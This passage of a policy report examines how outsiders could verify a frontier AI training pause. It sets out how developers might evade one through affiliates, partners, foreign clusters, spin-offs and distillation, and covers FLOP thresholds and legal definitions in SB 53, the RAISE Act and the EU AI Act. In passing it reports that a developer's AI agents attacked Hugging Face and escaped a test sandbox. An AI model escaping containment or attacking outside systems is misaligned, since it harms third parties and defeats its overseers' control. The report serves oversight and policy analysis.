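# Evading a Frontier AI Pause Through Affiliates, Partners, Overseas Clusters and Distributed Training

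## What a training pause is and how outsiders could check it

A training pause is a commitment or rule under which an AI developer temporarily stops training models beyond a stated level. A company can promise one, a government can order one, or states can agree on one. In each case, outsiders need a way to check whether training has stopped, because a developer could continue by moving the work to a subsidiary, a partner, computing power rented under another name, a data centre abroad, or a run spread over many sites. This became a practical problem in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both held back the training of their strongest models.

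### The delays of 2026

OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the latest models it meant to release, according to its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the later phase of training, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs and evaluations went on. OpenAI said it paused because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and because early tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking risk.

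OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, and that its agents had again escaped a sandbox, the sealed-off software environment in which developers test them. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

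Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects.

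In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to taking in "embedded evaluators", people from an outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, who have lasting access much like an employee's. They are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei called this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post that his company would do the same (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

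OpenAI published its own essay the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The company favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure, and its chief scientist had released OpenAI's own figures. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Another drawback is that perplexity would reveal a forbidden training run only after the run had produced a model, and only if the developer let somebody measure it.

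A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one generation of models and be moving its chips to later phases, as it would have done anyway. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that commenters had raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's August pause, since a pause for safety looks much like a training run that went badly when seen from outside. Another LessWrong commenter thought a sham would not last because somebody inside would expose it. None of this is evidence that either company misled anyone, but the public record alone cannot settle whether the pauses were genuine. An evaluator who can read the job logs of Anthropic's clusters could settle the question for those clusters in an afternoon, but would learn nothing about a run on someone else's machines.

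### Pausing, pacing, and who sets the rule

Pacing means slowing the development of stronger models without halting all training. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as matching the speed of AI development to what institutions can cope with, and complains that nobody has settled how to do it. Amodei, who firmly favors this approach, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

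By these definitions, Anthropic's delay is pacing, because one run starts late while the research around it continues. OpenAI's September step is closer to a pause, though it has no fixed length. Neither company defined its limit in terms an outsider could measure. Only the company can decide what "most advanced models" and "our next model" refer to, so a verifier cannot tell what would count as a breach.

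The effect of a pause also depends on what it slows down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that delaying pre-training by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve its successors (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). If the company kept that up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These estimates come from one forecasting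 model and have wide error bars, but they suggest that the measure outsiders can check more easily may also delay progress less. A large pre-training run occupies a building full of chips for weeks, while researchers' use of a finished model leaves no trace outside the company's software.

A promise by one company is the weakest form of either, because the company words it, interprets it and can take it back. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its capacity to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company's reputation is also a poor substitute for checking. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that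 at other times it does not.

A law binds anyone who meets its definitions and is backed by courts, fines and the power to demand documents. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already attach duties such as notification, risk assessment and incident reporting to large training runs, but neither orders anyone to stop training. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei goes further: he wants the government to be able to block a company's internal training runs, as well as its commercial releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Even such a law would apply only within the country's borders.

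An agreement between states is meant to extend a pause across borders. No court has authority over the parties, so each has to check for itself that the others comply. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training above a fixed size and limit how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored buildings.

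### How to count a training run

Rules of this kind need a unit. In pre-training, the first phase and usually the one with the heaviest communication between chips, a model reads a very large body of data and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. After every batch of text the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. The work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. One such operation is a FLOP, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. For pre-training there is a simple approximation:

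C = 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

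The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model also has to generate a great many attempts. A developer can use a lot of FLOP in this phase without starting any new pre-training. That compute would count toward a threshold on total FLOP but would fall outside a promise about pre-training alone.

Analysts convert FLOP into hardware using the Nvidia H100 chip as a unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. An H100's theoretical peak is about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day. At that rate, the example above would take roughly a million chip-days, or 10,000 H100s working together for about three and a half months. A cluster is a group of chips joined by fast links so that they can share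 one job.

The table lists the thresholds that matter most for a pause and how long a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take to reach each one at that rate.

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties | about 29 days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer counts as a "frontier developer", with duties of transparency and incident reporting | about 290 days |
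| Scher and colleagues (proposal), upper limit | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training | about 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal), lower limit | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring of the run | about 40 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal), chips | 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Registration of the chips, which may run only in a monitored facility | – |

The proposed treaty's limit is far below the thresholds in the two statutes. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned both training runs. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what size training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get out of the same number of FLOP. The second reason applies to every fixed threshold, including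 those of the EU and California.

The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, makes sense only alongside the FLOP limits. At the rate assumed here, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about two if the developer trained efficiently at 8-bit precision, where the chip is twice as fast. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. So one unregistered group of chips just under the limit can do a run that requires approval, but it cannot on its own do a forbidden one in any useful time. Whether many such groups could do a forbidden run together depends on how well training works over slow connections.

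### Why outsiders should be able to see a large run

Scher and colleagues argue that verification is feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Stated in full, the argument has six premises, and an evader needs to make only one of them false.

1. A stronger model needs a larger training run. This holds only roughly, because algorithms improve. It weakens by itself, without any effort from an evader.
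2. A run of that size takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of makers, so somebody can count the chips and follow where they go. The premise fails for chips that smugglers or careless record-keepers have dropped from the count.
3. The chips have to work side by side in a large building with a heavy supply of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and something like twice that with its share of servers, network and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 needs around 140 megawatts. A developer attacks this premise, the size of the site, by spreading one run over several data centres or over many small nodes.
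4. The building stands where the authority behind the pause can send an inspector. A developer that trains in a foreign data centre attacks the premise about territory.
5. Whoever operates the building knows for whom the chips are working. A developer that rents them through a front company attacks the premise about the identity of the customer.
6. That customer is the developer the pause binds. A subsidiary or partner that trains the model under its own name, perhaps quite openly, attacks the premise about the identity of the developer.

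If all six hold, a modest number of inspectors watching a modest number of buildings can tell whether a developer is complying with the pause.

The evasion routes hinder verification in different ways. If a developer uses a subsidiary, a partner or a front company, the data centre is as large and hot as before and satellites can still photograph it, but the verifier loses the link between the site and the developer that promised to pause. Company registers, contracts and know-your-customer checks can restore that link. A foreign site is just as visible, but the verifier needs the host government's cooperation to inspect it. Only splitting the site into smaller ones undermines the assumption that frontier training needs a large, detectable site, and better records help little in that case unless they also cover small lots of chips.

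Even if every premise holds, finding a data centre does not prove that it is training a model. A data centre that answers users' questions all day, work known as inference, holds the same chips as one that trains a new model and may draw similar power. Monitoring under the proposed treaty therefore begins with distinguishing inference from training. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips until engineers have built tamper-resistant mechanisms into them. OpenAI and Anthropic both run large, well-known clusters, and the simplest way for either to break a pause would be to train a model on those clusters and call it inference. A developer has reason to use a front company or a foreign site only once someone competent is monitoring its known clusters.

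### Companies that hide and states that hide

How hard it is to evade a pause depends heavily on who is hiding and from whom. A company's own government can demand its accounts, question its staff under oath, read customs and electricity records and, with a warrant, search its premises. The company also has to keep hundreds of engineers quiet, many of whom could move to a competitor next month. Hiding from rivals is easier because they can't get warrants and, under a voluntary arrangement, depend on embedded evaluators, published scores and gossip. Rivals also have the most to lose if a company cheats. In the passage that StanislavKrym copied, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

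A state trying to evade other states' checks controls many of the tools those checks depend on. To find chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power-consumption monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. But such a state writes its own mandatory reports, controls the grid operator's data, can put a cluster on a military base and can jail whistleblowers. Foreign verifiers would have to rely on satellites and other national technical means, spies, what they know about chip sales, and any inspection rights the treaty gives them. The proposal therefore lets the United States and China each verify compliance independently, so neither has to trust a common inspectorate.

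The two cases can merge. A company whose government ignores what it is doing, or quietly helps, can hide its training by the same means as a state, and a foreign verifier may be unable to tell which case it is dealing with.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Given that lead and the times in the table, there is little room to catch a violator during a run. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the proposed ban's threshold in three days and the European one in a month, before most governments could agree to send an inspection team. Verifiers therefore have to find a state's chips before the run begins. They can still investigate a domestic company afterwards, because a court can obtain logs, invoices and employees' testimony.

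## Which companies a pause binds: subsidiaries, affiliates and spin-offs

An investigator with the logs of a forbidden training run still has to show that the pause applied to the company that carried it out. Large developers are groups of legally separate companies. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of the AI lab DeepMind. If only Google promised to stop training large models, Isomorphic Labs could train one without breaking that promise.

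### Why a promise stops at the company that made it

In law, a company is a person separate from its owners. The House of Lords established this for English law in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), when it held that a bootmaker who owned almost all the shares in a company did not have to pay its debts. American courts apply the same general rule. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's factory merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the factory's polluting operations itself. Courts will disregard the separation if the owners have used the company as a sham, but they rarely do so, and whoever asks them to must prove the abuse.

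How far a promise reaches depends on which company in the group signs it. A parent can make its subsidiaries keep a promise because it appoints their directors, and lawyers often write this into a contract with the words "shall cause its subsidiaries to". A subsidiary has no such power over its parent or sister companies. If the company that employs the researchers signs but its holding company does not, the holding company can set up a second laboratory without anyone breaking a promise.

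A public announcement is weaker still, because usually no other party can sue over it. Amodei calls Anthropic's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. A court order reaches further, because under the US federal rules of civil procedure an injunction also binds anyone who knows of it and acts "in active concert or participation" with the company it names. A sister company that knowingly took over a forbidden training run could be in contempt of court.

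The developers' own safety frameworks do little to clarify which companies a pause would bind. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework use "we" and "our models". Most readers will take these terms to cover the whole group, but a subsidiary's lawyer could argue that "our models" excludes the subsidiary's model.

### Entity, activity or asset

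A pause written as an entity rule binds named companies and usually their affiliates, meaning companies that control them, that they control, or that share a controller with them. This gives the verifier known companies and buildings to start with. But the list goes out of date whenever somebody founds or reorganises a company, and a developer can move chips to a company that is not on it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules addressed to companies in this way. For a temporary pause, the government could require each company to spend all its compute on inference for outside customers. For pacing, it could require, for example, at least 70 percent for outside inference and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving up to 5 percent unrestricted. Auditors inside the company would check the split. A company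 with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then use 5,000 of them as it likes. If it first transferred 20,000 to an affiliate that the auditors do not count, it could still use 4,000 of the remaining 80,000 freely, so the group would have 24,000 unrestricted chips, almost five times what the rule intended. At the training rate assumed earlier, the affiliate's chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. An affiliate clause would prevent this if it covered that affiliate.

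An activity rule binds anyone who trains a model above a threshold, whatever the company's name or owner, so founding a new company doesn't evade it. But the verifier has no list of companies to start from and needs another way to detect training runs. The rule also has to define who "trains" a model when one company supplies the engineers and another supplies the chips.

An asset rule puts the duty on whoever holds the chips or the weights. One example is Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 16 unregistered H100-equivalents. Another was part of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required anyone who possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If chips move from one sister company to another, the duty moves with them, so corporate structure matters much less. However, the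 holder may rent out the chips without knowing what the customer is running, and anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them.

### How four texts define the developer

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) combines an activity test with an entity test. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which is a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries, which covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies.

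The definitions use "affiliate" only to count revenue. A frontier developer is "large", and has the heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A rich parent therefore cannot escape those duties by training in a subsidiary that has no revenue. But an affiliate that doesn't train models has no duties merely because it is affiliated with a frontier developer, and the definitions do not add the affiliates' FLOP together.

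A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statement about its compliance. If it writes a voluntary pause into the framework, California's attorney general can enforce it. The developer can later remove the pause, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The framework also only has to cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", so it need not extend to a model that a sister company trains.

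The California Legislature left "control" undefined in these definitions, though it has defined the word elsewhere. A state insurance statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, treats control as the power to direct another company, directly or indirectly. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates under SB 53 could include major investors. On that reading, Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, might count as an OpenAI affiliate, but not if control requires a majority of votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but only a small minority of its shares, so a private company he controls is under common control with Meta even if Meta owns none of it.

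New York borrowed most of California's wording. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and the governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the earlier compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

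The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so several companies that carry out a training run together may count as a single developer. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The EU AI Act imposes its duties on the "provider", which for a general-purpose model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The words "has it developed" cover a company that commissions a run from an affiliate and then sells the model. But the definition depends on a sale or release in the EU. A developer that trains a model abroad and uses it only for its own research may never become a provider, which is a serious gap if a pause is meant to stop training.

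Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies an existing model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, though this test is only indicative. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out earlier, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore stay below the threshold while adding slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, which would be enough to create a presumption of systemic risk if used to train a new model. The guidelines treat further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, so the compute used by an affiliate acting on the developer's instructions would not be counted separately.

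The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies only to companies that sign it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls are for companies "training and deploying frontier models", and its account of the two-page text mentions neither a FLOP threshold nor affiliates. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation. An auditor would presumably see only what its contract with the signatory allowed, and a signatory could comply fully while a sister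 company had no auditor.

### The Affiliates Rule

American export controls offer a more precise test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps lists of foreign companies that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that these restrictions historically did not extend to companies owned by a listed company. A subsidiary with a different name was unrestricted unless BIS listed it too. The Treasury's sanctions office already had a stricter practice of applying its sanctions to companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

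BIS adopted a similar test in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Lowenstein's *One Year Suspension of End User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* explains that the holdings of several restricted owners count together, and that a company covered by the rule can pass the restriction on to companies it owns. The rule would therefore cover a foreign company in which two listed companies each hold 25 percent. If a listed company owns half of A, and A owns half of B, the rule also covers B, although the listed company's economic share in B is only 25 percent.

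The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025, after trade negotiations between the United States and China, and it was due to return automatically a year later unless BIS acted (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). BIS then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*). As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force, so ownership by a listed company does not by itself bring a subsidiary under these restrictions.

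Even in force, the rule would not stop anyone from training a model, but it is a useful template for a pause. It has a gap that the wording of SB 53 does not. The rule extends restrictions from a listed company only to the companies it owns, so it does not cover the listed company's parent or a sister company under the same unlisted parent.

BIS uses a different test in its rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule applies when a data centre provides significant computing power to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A pause could similarly cover any customer whose ultimate parent is a company that has promised to stop. This test would cover sister companies as well as subsidiaries,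 but how it would apply to a joint venture with no majority owner is uncertain.

### Four test cases

The table shows the likely result for four arrangements a developer might use if a pause adopted each of these definitions. The last column assumes that the pause binds the developer and every company in which it owns at least 50 percent.

| Arrangement | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | 50 percent test |
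|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned foreign subsidiary | Caught as a trainer, if California can reach it | Caught if the model has a link to New York | Caught if it markets the model in the EU | Caught |
| 49 percent joint venture | Caught as a trainer; "large" status may depend on the meaning of "control" | Same, with a link to New York | Caught if it markets the model in the EU | Missed, unless other bound owners hold at least 1 percent |
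| Spin-off staffed by the paused team | Caught as a trainer, but probably not "large" at first | Same, with a link to New York | Caught if it markets the model in the EU | Missed |
| Two affiliates that train one model in turn, each below the threshold | Uncertain | Probably caught as a group, with a link to New York | Second affiliate caught if it adds over a third and markets the model in the EU | Both companies bound, but their FLOP not added together |

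A foreign subsidiary is the easiest case for an entity rule, because the developer normally discloses it in its accounts and can order it to stop. An activity rule in a national law is harder to enforce against the subsidiary, since a court in California may have no power over a company with no presence there. New York's act covers only models that operate "in whole or in part" in the state, but that arguably includes the subsidiary's model if the parent's employees use it in Manhattan.

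A joint venture with a 49 percent stake shows why ownership percentage alone is a poor test. The paused developer may supply the engineers and the chief executive, hold a veto over the budget and have an option to buy the remaining shares, yet still fall one point short of a 50 percent threshold. A control test can take all of this into account, but it invites disputes about what control means. The outcome of such a dispute also affects the venture's duties under SB 53. If the venture has no revenue and its 49 percent owner is not an affiliate, it does not count as a "large" developer unless the majority owner's revenue brings the total above $500 million. It would still have to publish a short report when it released the model, but it would not need a safety framework.

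Spin-offs are harder to deal with because their founders may not be trying to evade the pause. Anthropic began in 2021 when a group of employees left OpenAI. California law voids most non-compete clauses, so a paused developer often could not stop its researchers from leaving. An activity rule applies to the new company as soon as it starts a large enough training run, which is the strongest argument for such a rule. SB 53's revenue test may not cover the company, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no sales in the previous year is not a large frontier developer unless it has a high-revenue affiliate.

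To tell whether a spin-off is a new competitor or is continuing a forbidden run, a verifier would look at what the team took with it. Weights, training code or a block of chips from the old employer would suggest a continuation, as would an agreement to sell the finished model back. Rules that track assets are most useful here. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, which would record the sale of an existing frontier model to the spin-off. The sale of a half-trained model that has not reached 10^26 FLOP would probably not trigger that duty.

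If two affiliates each use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train separate models, both models are below SB 53's threshold. But if the second affiliate instead continues training from the first one's weights, the finished model is a frontier model, because SB 53 counts the original run together with later modifications, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. It is less clear whether either affiliate is a frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Each affiliate has used only half the total. California could argue that the second affiliate inherits the first one's count, while the affiliate would answer that it never used that much. New York's wording about persons acting in concert offers a way to resolve this question.

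California's campaign-finance law has a clearer rule. Under the version in Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), the state adds together political contributions from different entities when the same person, or a majority of the same people, directs those contributions. A pause could add up FLOP the same way, counting all the training that one person or group directs toward a single model, whichever company pays for it.

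### Records a verifier would need

All of these tests require information about who owns and directs whom. When the Affiliates Rule first took effect, many exporters could not readily get ownership records for the companies they dealt with, according to Fenwick, and Egan and colleagues advised clients to use the suspension to fill such gaps. A verifier dealing with a developer that has signed a pause would be in a better position than those exporters, who had to investigate outside companies, because the agreement can require the developer to disclose its group's structure.

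The RAISE Act is a partial model. The New York State Senate's text requires a large developer to disclose every name under which it does business. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must also list everyone who holds, or held in the previous five years, a beneficial interest of 5 percent or more. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent. This list covers only owners, and the act's other required disclosures do not include subsidiaries, sister companies or minority stakes in joint ventures, which a paused developer would be most likely to use.

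Under a pause, a developer would need to file a dated chart of every company in its group and every stake above a low level, perhaps 10 percent, and update it within days of a change. Percentages alone would miss the joint venture described above, so the filing should include shareholder agreements, rights to appoint directors, vetoes and options to buy shares. It should also list transfers of chips, weights and research staff, because these can reveal that a training run has continued after the shares changed hands. Verifiers would need other evidence to catch a company that lies about its owners or leaves out a shell company, but if complete filings were required, failing to disclose an affiliate would itself be a breach, which verifiers could prove without first proving what the affiliate had trained.

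## Partner firms that train on shared models and know-how

In the partner route, an independent firm that is not itself under a pause trains the next model from a paused developer's weights, code, data or methods. The developer can still meet the exact terms of its own promise to pause. The firm needs no ownership tie to the developer, so a complete chart of the developer's corporate group would not reveal the training run.

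Some partners have the developer's consent, usually through a licence. Other firms copy a model without permission, mostly by collecting its answers and training on them. A pause can forbid a developer from handing over its weights, but it creates no contract with the firms that copy without permission.

### What can pass between two developers

A partner that received a model's finished weights could skip the whole pre-training run, but any estimate of its savings is rough because developers don't publish what each ingredient of a model cost. For example, Ehsan (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that Microsoft pre-trained its own recent model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips over 38 days in August and September 2026. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, or nearly $60 million at an assumed price of $4 an hour. If each chip counts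 as 2.5 H100s and runs at the rate assumed earlier, the total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

The final training run often accounts for less than half the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of several leading models, including GPT-4.

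The last column of the table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| What passes | What the partner can skip | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a finished base model | The pre-training run and the experiments behind it | Nearly all the pre-training cost |
| Weights of a half-trained model | The part already done | In proportion to how far the run had got |
| Training code | Months of engineering and some failed runs | Mostly time; the partner still pays for the run |
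| Training data | Collecting and filtering text, building tasks for reinforcement learning | Considerable money and time, but little compute |
| Research results | Experiments that led nowhere | Possibly the largest, since a better method also shrinks the run |
| Staff | Rediscovering what nobody wrote down | Time more than money, since the partner now pays the salaries |
| Model outputs | Writing examples for the later phases of training | Much of the data for those phases, little of the pre-training |

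Verifiers should pay attention to shared research results, even though they take up little space, because they can reduce the compute a partner needs. Microsoft says that MAI-Base-2 needed between a quarter and a twelfth of the pre-training FLOP that DeepSeek's best open base model would need for the same quality. If a paused developer shared methods that cut compute by a factor of four, a partner could shrink the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out earlier to 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. The methods might fit into a few pages of notes. Weights are much larger. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A company that monitors its network should notice a file of that size leaving, but someone could also carry it out on a single hard drive.

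### What Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology

OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, its main cloud provider and a major shareholder, is the best-documented licence between two large developers. The companies have rewritten it twice since October 2025. The first revision extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2025). These include rights to model weights, architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models.

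Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were to end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The research covers OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models and models intended only for internal use, so withholding a model from the public would not by itself withhold it from Microsoft.

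Microsoft (2026) announced the second revision in April. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sign technology-sharing deals with other companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so a verifier can no longer assume that Microsoft is the only possible partner. The April announcement omits the research rights, the expert panel and the limits on compute described below, so outsiders can't be sure whether those terms still apply.

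The October 2025 agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies did not publish the thresholds, but Microsoft described them as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. A cap that high would not help enforce a pause at today's frontier, but it does show that two developers can write a compute limit into a licence.

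Microsoft has since used this freedom. It pre-trained MAI-Base-2 at about the time OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told staff that the model beats the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the compute. That comparison depends on private tests. Microsoft also plans to license the weights to "trusted partners", who could then build on them.

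None of this was evasion. Microsoft had not promised to pause, and there is no public evidence that it trained MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's weights or outputs. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says the company trained an earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, from the ground up without distilling other companies' models. But an inspector inside OpenAI could not have determined whether Microsoft's run drew on OpenAI's methods. Microsoft is also not among the six companies that signed the White House accord in September.

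### When the team moves with the licence

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, along with another co-founder and most of the staff. As part of the deal, it reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

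Microsoft bought no controlling stake, so a 50 percent ownership test would not have covered the deal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority nevertheless decided in September 2024 that the team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to a business, which made the deal a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition.

A pause could use this test. If most of a paused developer's pre-training team moved to one company that also licensed the developer's models, a verifier could treat that company as the successor to the paused programme and apply the pause to it too. The test would not catch a few researchers who resign separately, though they may have the most valuable knowledge. A rule that stopped them from taking new jobs would conflict with California's ban on most non-compete clauses.

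### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, records its answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. It can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. For each token of an answer, the training program reduces this quantity:

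L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

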